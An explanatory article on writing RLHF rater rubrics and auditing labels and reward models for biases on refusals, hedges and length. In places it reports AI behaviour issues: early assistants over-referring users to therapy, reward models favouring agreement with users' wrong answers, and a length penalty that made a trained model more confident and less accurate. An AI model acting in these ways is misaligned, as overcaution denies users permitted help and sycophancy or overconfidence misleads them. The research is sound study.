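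Most of what is known about users themselves comes from companies. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. In March it cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" from another and said the update directly reflected user feedback. In May it announced "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". These notes suggest that many people found the answers too long or cluttered, but they include no figures, and dissatisfied people are more likely to send feedback. Companies also save money when their models write less.

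Changing response length can have side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, released less than a week earlier to improve response length, because its monitoring tools detected more content flags. OpenAI doesn't explain the connection.

A randomised trial would be stronger evidence than raters' judgments or users' complaints. A developer could give some users shorter answers by default for several weeks and others longer ones, then compare how often each group finished their task, had to ask again, or changed the length setting. Counting follow-up questions alone wouldn't be enough, because a person may ask again if the answer was too thin or if it made them curious.

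Without such a trial, a developer could still have raters do something closer to what users do. Each rater would see only one response and use it to carry out a task, such as choosing between two necklaces for a described person, rather than judge which response is better. If the longer response leads to better choices, its length is justified. If raters make the same choices but feel surer of them, the extra words have only raised their confidence, as the long explanations did for participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

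Any rule on length should also give way to the user's wishes. OpenAI classes its length clause as a guideline, which users can override, even implicitly. For example, someone who asks for a thorough comparison of gold and silver wants more than 38 words, and someone who writes "quick question" wants fewer than 356. Raters need to look for such signs in the prompt before they decide an answer is too long.

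## Putting the rules into one rubric and training raters on it

A rubric has to specify the order in which raters apply its rules. The refusal with redirection in the tracker example has 31 words, while "I can't help with that" has five, so a rater who applied the length rule before the refusal rule would choose the bare refusal. Applying the length rule first would also lead a rater to choose "The canal opened in 1867", which has five words, over "I think the canal opened in 1869, but I'm not certain of the year", which has 14. Warnings are harder still, because a rater could count the sentence about a spark near a car battery as necessary caution or as padding.

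### Four ways to order the rules

| Method | How it produces a verdict | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Raters compare on the most important criterion and move to the next only if the responses are equal | Easy to teach | A tiny difference on one criterion outweighs a huge difference on the next |
| Threshold, then comparison | Raters reject responses that fail a minimum, then compare the rest | Sets firm limits without rewarding excess caution | Responses near the minimum easily change places |
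| Weighted scores | Raters score each criterion, and a formula adds the scores | Allows trade-offs | Brevity can make up for a dangerous error |
| Separate labels, combined later | Raters judge each criterion on its own, and the developer joins the results | The developer can change the balance without new labels | Raters never judge the trade-off |

Weights also cause problems when criteria overlap. Suppose a refusal with redirection scores one point more than a bare refusal for helpfulness but one point less for brevity, because offering a useful alternative makes it longer. If the two criteria have equal weights, the refusals tie, even though the refusal rule favours the redirection.

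Like a minimum safety score, strict priority works best when it rests on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains a listed item.

### Separate labels at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the labels used to train its early assistants. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

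Reward models trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model that has learned to favour compliance will score the wrong response higher when the user wants help with a robbery. Training on both kinds of label mostly solved the problem, especially for larger models. The researchers suggest that a model trained this way may first identify the kind of prompt and then score the response accordingly.

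Separate collection doesn't settle borderline requests, though. Raters would probably choose the list of hiding places if the tracker question were in the helpfulness task, but they would mark the same list as the worse response in the harmlessness task, so whoever sorts the prompts decides the outcome. The balance between caution and help also depends on the proportion of prompts from each task. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and the researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing any rater's instructions.

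One advantage is that a developer can replace half of the human labels with a model's. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues trained their starting models on human labels for helpfulness alone, then used a model to grade harmlessness.

Meta gave its raters separate guidelines as well. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters in the safety task also recorded which responses were safe. In 18 per cent of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47 per cent both were, and in 35 per cent neither was. Meta excluded any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so safety always took priority over the rater's preference in the data.

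Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected the conflict between the two goals to make a single model's task harder. On safety pairs, the safety model predicted raters' choices 64.5 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8 per cent. The gap was wider on helpfulness pairs, where the safety model scored 56.2 per cent and the helpfulness model 63.2 per cent. Meta had included some safety pairs in the helpfulness model's training data, which may explain why that model did not fall below chance on safety as Anthropic's did.

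A threshold then determined which score counted:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses this threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe ones. For prompts without a tag, the unsafe responses it missed would be scored on helpfulness alone.

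The formula can also rank a flagged response too highly. In an invented example, an untagged prompt gets a dangerous answer that scores 0.14 for safety and a bare refusal that scores 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness. The formula gives the dangerous answer a reward of 0.14 and the refusal 0.05, so the dangerous answer ranks higher despite failing the safety threshold. A rubric can avoid this by ranking every response that passes the threshold above every response that fails it.

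More recent published methods still separate safety from helpfulness in some way. Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe material out of NVIDIA's 2025 collection, so their raters rarely had to weigh one against the other. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Outsiders don't know whether either approach is typical of the leading companies.

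If raters score each response on its own, the higher-scoring response may not be the one they would choose side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that the two formats disagreed in 58 per cent of 500 human comparisons, counting cases where only one format produced a tie. In some pairs, raters gave the denser response a higher score but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison. Much of the disagreement may be noise, because a rater's direct comparison matched the verdict of three others only about 63 per cent of the time. Still, a developer who wants separate labels for preference training would do better to ask raters "Which response is more accurate?" than to subtract one accuracy score from another.

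### The trade-off rule in InstructGPT's evaluation

OpenAI tried to write a rule for the whole trade-off when it evaluated InstructGPT. Raters were normally to prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They could prefer the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

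If two outputs were about equally helpful but false or harmful in different ways, raters gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user. If they couldn't tell, they marked a tie. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

This gives raters far more guidance than "choose the more helpful, honest and harmless response", but they must still interpret several of the words themselves. The narrower versions in the table are suggestions.

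| Wording | What the rater has to decide | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| "most tasks" | Which tasks are exceptions | List every exception |
| "much more helpful" | How big the gap must be | The other output gives the user nothing to act on |
| "slightly less truthful / harmless" | Whether one wrong figure is slight | No false claim that leaves the user worse off than no answer |
| "high stakes domain" | Whether car repair belongs on a list that ends in "etc." | A mistake could cause injury, legal trouble or a serious financial loss |
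| "similarly helpful" | How close is close enough | Both outputs let the user take the same next step |
| "more likely to cause harm" | Whether a probable small harm outweighs an unlikely grave one | Compare the gravest harm first |
| "end user" | Whether other people count | Anyone the answer could affect |
| "best judgment" | Everything the rule leaves out | Mark a tie or "cannot judge" |

The subject of a question is also a poor guide to its stakes. A question about how to spell "ibuprofen" is medical but harmless. Starting a car with jump leads can injure someone, yet it is not on the list. "End user" is particularly unclear because the instructions define it as the people most affected by the task, which for the tracker question may mean the person under surveillance rather than the one typing.

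Even if raters agree on what every word means, the rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose the task is low-stakes, "slightly less" means one point, and "much more" means at least three. Output A scores 10 for truthfulness and 2 for helpfulness, B scores 9 and 5, and C scores 8 and 8. B beats A and C beats B, because each is three points more helpful and only one point less truthful. But C is two points less truthful than A, so the exception doesn't apply and A beats C.

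A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each output a single score, so it can't represent a circular preference among three outputs. If raters judge all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score. The circle arises because the rule depends on the size of the gap between two outputs. A rubric can prevent this by having raters categorize each output separately, for example as "contains a serious error", before comparing the categories.

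### Turning a public document into rater instructions

When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, it said the document was meant to guide researchers and data labelers who create RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form, although parts drew on its existing RLHF documentation. It acknowledged that broad objectives such as assisting the user and benefiting humanity settle only some clear-cut choices between two actions. It added rules for high-stakes matters, and defaults that users or developers can override.

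Raters need to know which faults are worse, because both responses in a pair may fall short of a description of good behaviour. For example, the 2024 Spec limited refusals to one sentence and barred preaching. If one refusal is a single judgemental sentence and the other is two polite sentences with a useful alternative, each breaks one of these rules, so the rubric has to rank the two faults.

The Spec has since changed a good deal, and so has its stated use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for people. The Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction, so raters who had only the Spec might lack details they need. Raters also can't use some passages to compare responses, such as OpenAI's promise about its own use of system messages.

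A writer can turn the rest into a rubric by deciding, for each clause that applies to a visible response, what a rater should do when one response breaks it, when both do, and when it conflicts with another clause.

OpenAI's test of a rule's wording is whether one reader, given a realistic prompt, can write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. A rubric writer can try this with two colleagues before paying any raters.

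The Spec's examples come close to preference pairs. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply gives a plan, and the rejected one starts by asking the user to consider the ethics. Raters also need examples of middling responses, such as the one in Anthropic's 2022 instructions for a question about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The worst response invented a fare of $317. A good response said only that it couldn't search the internet, and the best one also estimated the fare at a few hundred dollars.

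### A model rubric

This proposed rubric combines the rules for refusals, hedges and length. It requires a sheet for each prompt that lists any forbidden content, a reference answer if one exists, and how many of ten sampled responses agree on the answer.

*Version 1.0*

Raters should read the whole conversation, any instructions from the company running the service, and the prompt sheet before they read the responses. They should assume that the user will act on the answer without checking it, but can ask a follow-up question if something is missing.

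Work through the steps in order. Stop at the first one that separates the responses, and record its number.

1. Forbidden content: a response with anything on the sheet's forbidden list loses to one without. If both contain some, mark "neither acceptable".
2. Serious errors: a response with no serious error beats one with a hedged serious error, which beats one that states a serious error as fact.
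3. Help: prefer the response that gives the user more of what they need to act. Ignore details this user wouldn't miss. A partial answer that admits what it leaves out beats a refusal with redirection, which beats a bare refusal.
4. Hedges: if both give the same correct answer and at least eight of the ten samples agree with it, prefer the plain version. If fewer agree, prefer the version that hedges the uncertain claim.
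5. Length: prefer the response with less padding.
6. Tie: mark a tie if no step separates the responses.

Raters should mark "cannot judge" if the verdict depends on a fact they can't settle in ten minutes, and they should write down that fact. They shouldn't guess, or choose the hedged response just because they are unsure.

Definitions:

- A serious error is a false claim that would leave this user worse off than no answer.
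- A hedge marks a particular claim as uncertain. A general disclaimer doesn't count.
- A redirection gives the real reason for refusing and an alternative the user can use. A general offer of help doesn't count.
- Padding is text that this user could lose without missing it.

| Line | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Permitted: "Thieves can copy a key's signal, so keep the key in a shielded pouch." | Forbidden: the same advice, plus how to build the copying device |
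| Serious error | Serious: gives the last train as 23.40 when it leaves at 23.10 | Minor: gives the right time but the wrong platform, which the station's screens will correct |
| Hedge | Counts: "I think it leaves at 23.40, but check before you set out." | Doesn't count: "It leaves at 23.40. AI can make mistakes." |
| Redirection | Counts: "I won't explain how to open the car, in case it isn't yours. A locksmith can check and help." | Doesn't count: "I can't help with that, but ask me something else!" |
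| Partial answer | Admits the gap: "I've left out how the device works." | Hides it: describes the theft vaguely, as if that were all there is to say |
| Plain or hedged | Plain wins: nine of ten samples give the same year | Hedged wins: six of ten do |
| Padding | Keep: "This command erases the drive, so back up your files first." | Padding: "Always take care when using a computer." |
| Tie or "cannot judge" | Tie: both give the right year in similar words | Cannot judge: they disagree about a drug interaction, and so do the sources |

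The forbidden list replaces most of the earlier table of requests. If someone announces a plan to steal a car, the list includes every part of the answer, because they should get no help with it. For a harmless question, the list is empty. After rejecting the forbidden responses, raters can use the same order of helpfulness for both requests.

The rubric defines serious errors by their effect on the user, so a refusal doesn't beat every flawed answer. A program with an obvious, easily fixed bug may still be better than no program, but an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is worse than a refusal. The length step rarely decides a pair, but a padded answer still can't win at the help step by adding a trivial fact, because raters ignore details the user wouldn't miss.

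The rubric requires someone to prepare a sheet for every prompt, and much of the difficulty of the refusal rule lies in writing the forbidden list. Raters' judgments of which response helps more could still form a circle if they treat small differences as equal.

### Three answers to a medical question

A user writes: "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the three responses are invented.

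- Response A: "Yes. Take 400 mg with food."
- Response B: "Probably not. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect, so ask a pharmacist how much you can take. If the headache is sudden and severe, or you've hit your head, get emergency help."
- Response C: "I can't give medical advice. Please speak to a doctor."

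| Step | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden content | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 2. Serious errors | B wins | C wins | Equal |
| 3. Help | – | – | B wins |

The order is B, C, A. Raters settle it before they reach the length step, so it doesn't matter that B is eight times as long as A. They also don't have to decide whether "Please speak to a doctor" counts as a redirection, because B gives more help than any refusal. InstructGPT's evaluation rule should lead to the same order, because medical advice was on its list of high-stakes domains, so the exception for much more helpful answers would not apply.

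The later steps would matter if B were slightly different. If B opened with a plain "No" and nine of ten samples also advised against ibuprofen, it would beat the version with "Probably not" at step 4. If B added a paragraph on the history of warfarin, it would still beat C but lose to the original B at step 5. The warning about a severe headache isn't padding, because bleeding in the brain is a danger of taking warfarin.

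These verdicts depend on the rater knowing that A is wrong, so the prompt sheet should state the drug interaction and cite a source. If it doesn't, a rater who can't confirm the interaction within ten minutes should mark "cannot judge" and write "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" for a pharmacist to answer.

### Choosing raters and giving them practice

Developers have chosen raters in different ways. OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT partly on how often their labels matched its researchers' labels, with a flexible cutoff of 75 per cent. Anthropic invited about 30 workers into a select group, choosing those from Mechanical Turk mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. Bai and colleagues later found what they considered poor agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, at about 63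 per cent.

NVIDIA required raters to have relevant degrees for science and mathematics questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for questions in other languages. Raters could search the internet but not use language models. For an earlier collection, NVIDIA also ran a training course and admitted only people who passed preliminary assignments.

Written instructions alone may not change what raters do. Anthropic warned raters in its detailed instructions that the model often invented websites and that they should view any link with great suspicion. Yet Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. It isn't clear whether the warning came before or after they noticed this. Either way, a practice item with a broken link would quickly show whether a rater checks links.

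Practice items should be borderline cases under the rubric's rules, each with an agreed verdict and an explanation that raters see after answering. Scoring each rule separately identifies raters who do well overall but have misunderstood one rule, such as the one on hedging. Each rule needs more than a few items, because someone who guesses between two options has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only a 5 per cent chance of at least eight out of ten.

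The developer should leave out pairs that divided careful raters in the pilot, unless the new rubric settles them. Anthropic tried having workers review one another's conversations and found that those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Ranking raters by agreement alone would therefore penalise people for taking on difficult topics.

Training can also change how strongly raters express a preference. In NVIDIA's data, raters managed by one company mostly marked one response as "better", while those managed by another clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, although the prompts also differed. A developer who uses raters from several companies should give them all the same practice items and compare the results before collecting the main data.

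### Rulings and version numbers

Raters will soon see a pair of responses that the rubric doesn't tell them how to judge. Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with their select workers on Slack. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* warns that new people struggle to catch up when clarifications exist only in a chat channel, and recommends recording questions and outcomes in a shared spreadsheet.

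An entry in such a log might read as follows (the case is invented):

*Ruling 14, version 1.1. The user asked for a one-word answer, and one response added a warning about a dangerous dose. Prefer the response with the warning. The user's request for brevity doesn't outweigh information that prevents serious harm. Decided at step 3.*

OpenAI compares this process to the way courts interpret a written constitution. The comparison is useful up to a point, but raters can't study hundreds of past cases before assigning each label. When several rulings follow the same principle, the writer should add that principle to the next version of the rubric, keep the clearest case as an example, and remove the rest from the raters' copy.

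Mercor advises developers to number both major and minor versions of a rubric and to attach the version number to every completed task. Otherwise they may train a model on labels that follow an abandoned rule, or penalise raters for mistakes that weren't mistakes at the time. For example, a rater who strictly applied the 2024 Spec's one-sentence limit on refusals would choose "I can't help with that" over the two-sentence redirection in the tracker example, and that label would be wrong under the model rubric.

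The rater's record of which step decided the pair is just as useful. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most annotation projects lose the link between a label and the guideline behind it, and proposes recording both. Suppose the developer has 10,000 labels, of which step 4 decided 600, step 5 decided 900, and 500 were ties. If the hedge rule at step 4 changes, raters need to recheck only those 2,000 labels, because the other pairs were decided at earlier steps. The record won't always be accurate, since a rater may choose on instinct and then look for a step that fits.

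### Precise instructions, agreement and the trained model

The clearest evidence that detailed instructions increase agreement comes from research on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The agreement measures in the table include Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

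| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinions, which suggests that they fell back on personal views. A rubric that defines "helpful" in one sentence may likewise have little effect on how raters judge responses.

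Choosing between two long responses is harder than labelling a single post, so the gain for preference pairs could be smaller. Raters also need more time to learn more detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators, and caution that some subjectivity remains however thorough the instructions are.

Agreement figures from finished datasets are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's collection, which they attribute to recruitment, quality control and filtering. Filtering alone can create a lot of agreement. For example, five raters might give a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour one response and positive numbers the other. Keeping only the three closest labels (1, 2 and 2) turns a three-to-two split into a unanimous preference.

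It is much less certain that precise instructions produce a better model. Röttger and colleagues didn't train one. NVIDIA's reward models beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on a standard test, but the company had changed the prompts, responses and raters as well as the guidelines.

Precise rules should at least strengthen the training signal by making raters' labels more consistent. In a hypothetical example, if raters follow a rule 70 per cent of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the response the rule favours and the alternative. If clearer wording raises this to 90 per cent, the gap grows to about 2.2, and training pushes the policy harder towards whatever the rule favours. That helps if the rule is right, but a wrong rule, such as one that rewards a hedge on every medical answer, will do more damage when it is clear than when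 it is vague.

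## Testing the labels and the trained model

When a new model rambles or refuses too much, the cause may be the labels, the reward model or the policy's training. Checking them in that order shows which one to fix. If the labels already favour long answers, correcting the reward model only hides the problem. A better rubric won't help if the labels are sound but the reward model still favours long answers.

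### Testing the labels

The most direct test is a matched pair, two responses that differ only in the feature being tested. The developer mixes these pairs into raters' ordinary work, so that raters don't treat them as an exam, and compares the labels with the verdicts the rubric requires. In the invented examples below, the museum closes at five, and the verdicts follow the model rubric.

| Feature | Response A | Response B | Correct verdict |
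|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge on a true claim | "The museum closes at five." | "I think the museum closes at five, but check." | A, if at least eight of ten samples agree |
| Hedge on a false claim | "The museum closes at six." | "I think the museum closes at six, but check." | B |
| Refusal style | Declines and gives no reason | Declines, says why and suggests a locksmith | B |
| Refusal style at equal length | Declines, says why and suggests a locksmith | Declines and apologises at the same length | A |
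| Padding | A complete recipe | The same recipe with a summary that repeats it | A |
| Missing content | A recipe with no oven temperature | The same recipe with the temperature | B |

Each feature needs two kinds of pair. A rater who always chooses the shorter response will get the padding pair right and the missing-content pair wrong, and one who always prefers a hedge will fail only on the true claim. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* uses a similar design to train reward models, combining pairs with similar content but different lengths and pairs with different content but similar lengths.

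A developer needs a fair number of verdicts for each row. With 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so guessing could produce 55 correct verdicts but is very unlikely to produce 70. Because matched pairs are artificial, it also helps to check ordinary pairs for the same bias.

Suppose that raters gave both responses the same content score in 400 ordinary pairs, and that the longer response won 248 of them, or 62 per cent. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/400), about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 57 to 67 per cent. The longer response would win about half the time if length made no difference, so the rubric is not keeping length neutral. The result is even worse under the model rubric, because pairs with equal content go to the length step, where the response with more padding should lose.

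This result could be misleading for two reasons. First, a rater may give both responses 4 out of 5 and still find the longer one slightly better. Reading a sample of the 248 pairs would show how often that happened. Second, the interval assumes that the verdicts are independent. If 150 of them came from one rater who prefers long answers, the true uncertainty is larger.

A regression can use all the pairs, including those with unequal content. It replaces the single score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for content and a term for length:

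P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × content difference + g × length difference)))

The developer fits c, the weight on content, and g, the weight on length, to the labels. If g is 0.25 per 100 words, a response that is 200 words longer and equal in content wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 per cent, of the time. If c is 1 per point of content, 400 extra words are worth as much to these raters as one point. The developer can add terms for hedges, refusals or headings to the same formula.

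A single length term treats every extra 100 words alike, although going from 50 words to 150 may matter more than going from 900 to 1,000. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming that the effect of length is linear, and fits a curve instead. For an audit, splitting the pairs into groups by relative length is usually enough. Suppose the longer response won 108 of the 200 pairs in which it was less than twice as long as the other (54 per cent), and 140 of the 200 in which it was at least twice as long (70 per cent). The first result is compatible with no bias, so the new rule and its practice items should concentrate on the larger differences.

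### Preferences that nobody listed

Both tests find only the preferences that the developer thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find others. The researchers turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input by a few features from a limited set, then learns the most common ways paired responses differ. The researchers used 32 features for each dataset, and about four applied to a typical pair.

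A language model writes a description of each feature from five pairs in which the feature is strong. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits pairs that the model wasn't given. They then run a logistic regression, with a term for length, to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred.

The steps before the regression don't need labels, so a developer can run them before paying any raters. They would show, for instance, whether the responses differ in how they refuse.

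Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. In votes from LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), the strongest preference was against refusals. Responses that refused had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found refusals of toxic requests alongside responses that often contained unsafe content. Voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe response.

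Raters of Anthropic's public data had the opposite preference. Responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. Combining the two datasets therefore mixes labels made under conflicting rules. In the Anthropic data, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question also had a win rate 14 points lower, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

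They then tried to repair the data by swapping the winner and the loser in the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a small reward model on the result. With 1,000 pairs swapped, its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the original votes had taught the reward model to favour wrong responses. Accuracy on the rest of the test changed by less than the margin of error.

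A score of 46.2 per cent is still poor. All 1,000 swaps favour a refusal, and some may have rewarded an unnecessary one. Anyone who copies this repair should first read a sample of the pairs, and should also test the new reward model on harmless requests.

The method's features capture only about two thirds of what a trained reward model learns about which response wins, and they show correlation, not cause. In one dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. As far as Movva and colleagues could tell, this was because sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, not because the raters were hostile to the environment. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The method therefore can't show whether raters reward confident errors, and a developer still needs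 matched pairs with a reference answer to test that.

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, has a language model write a short list of principles that would reproduce the labels. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences, including a preference for unsafe answers among LMArena votes, which the earlier method missed.

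### Five reward models and their biases

Developers can test a reward model with the same matched pairs, and they can use thousands because they don't have to pay annotators. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three come from the company Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and all four are close to the best available. The fifth is a model from 2023 based on DeBERTa.

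For the length test, the researchers collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in a set of school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then had a language model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. A good reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one as often after the lengthening as before.

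| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards long responses. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but picks the correct one 84 per cent of the time when it is much longer. The four newer models are biased towards short responses. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long ones, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that a short wrong solution scores higher than a long correct one. The lengthened solutions might contain new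 mistakes, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy, but the correction in the last column recovers most of the drop for three of the four models.

A reward model can favour longer responses in one setting and penalise them in another. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork Llama 8B rose somewhat with length (a correlation of 0.27), although the same model penalised verbose maths. A developer therefore has to test for length bias on the kinds of prompt that the policy will receive.

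The hedging test used multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell by 9.4 points for DeBERTa and by between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models.

Hedging was also a disadvantage when the answer was wrong. On maths questions, the four newer models preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without a hedge less than 6 per cent of the time. Under a rubric that rewards honesty, that figure should be close to 100. The exception was the Allen Institute's model, which chose the hedged version 63 per cent of the time on one of the four benchmarks. These tests used a single stock phrase and very short answers, so the penalty may differ for a specific hedge in a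 long reply.

### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require new labels from raters or any retraining. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over many verbose responses and again over concise responses to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

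corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α = 1, nothing remains in that direction. If h were only two numbers, (3, 4), and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from the corrected list.

Using the same method with hedged and plain answers cut the average hedging penalty from 22.6 points to close to zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent after this correction and fell to 69.3 per cent after the length correction. In a test closer to real use, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to unseen maths problems, and the length correction raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

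The hedging correction can make a model's rankings worse. On maths questions that Skywork Llama 8B could get right, the correction reduced how often it ranked the plain correct answer above the hedged one from 100 to 60 per cent. The best correction strength (α) also varies by model. In a related experiment with stated confidence levels, α = 1 more than doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one model, but reduced it by more than half in another, which did best with α = 0.5.

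When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreeing with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this bias without making the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

### Corrections that cause a different fault

A correction can do what it was designed to do and still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

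reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens/100

They ran the training with λ at 0, 4 and 8, four times each. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The chance that the model expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent.

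Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty was the cause. The researchers suggest that hedges were easy to cut because they take up words and reward models already score them lower. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to reason. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one small policy and one reward model. Still, a developer who measured only length, with or without MMLU, would have called the correction a success, because scores on that multiple-choice test didn't change.

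Lamparth and colleagues argue that tests of the reward model alone can't rule out this kind of failure. Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only quality matters to users. Removing the length term changes the average quality of responses after training by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's responses. With β = 1, quality falls by half a standard deviation if the correlation is 0.5 and rises by the same amount if it is −0.5. The same rule applies to confidence. Only the starting model differs between the two cases, so the reward model is identical and gets the same scores on any fixed benchmark.

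Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction on the same five reward models as in *One Bias After Another*. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how scores depend on length, subtracts the estimate, and reported consistent improvements in four combinations of policy and reward model. In the retest, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure mixes differences between prompts, some of which need longer answers, with differences between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before it. The share of correct maths solutions picked by one reward model fell by 3.6 points.

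The linear correction by Fein and colleagues did better in the retest but also lowered quality with one of the five reward models. The two papers share three authors, so a test by another group would be useful.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) examines length corrections that go too far. The researchers compared four reward models trained on WebGPT, a dataset that Singhal and colleagues had also used. The first had no correction. The second learned from pairs balanced by length, as in the earlier study. The third used Odin, an existing method that splits the reward into a quality score and a length score and keeps only the quality score. The fourth used the researchers' own method, which adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so length can count for more in "Explain to me like I'm five" than in a question with a short factual answer.

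| | No correction | Balanced pairs | Odin | Weight set by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on raters' choices | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
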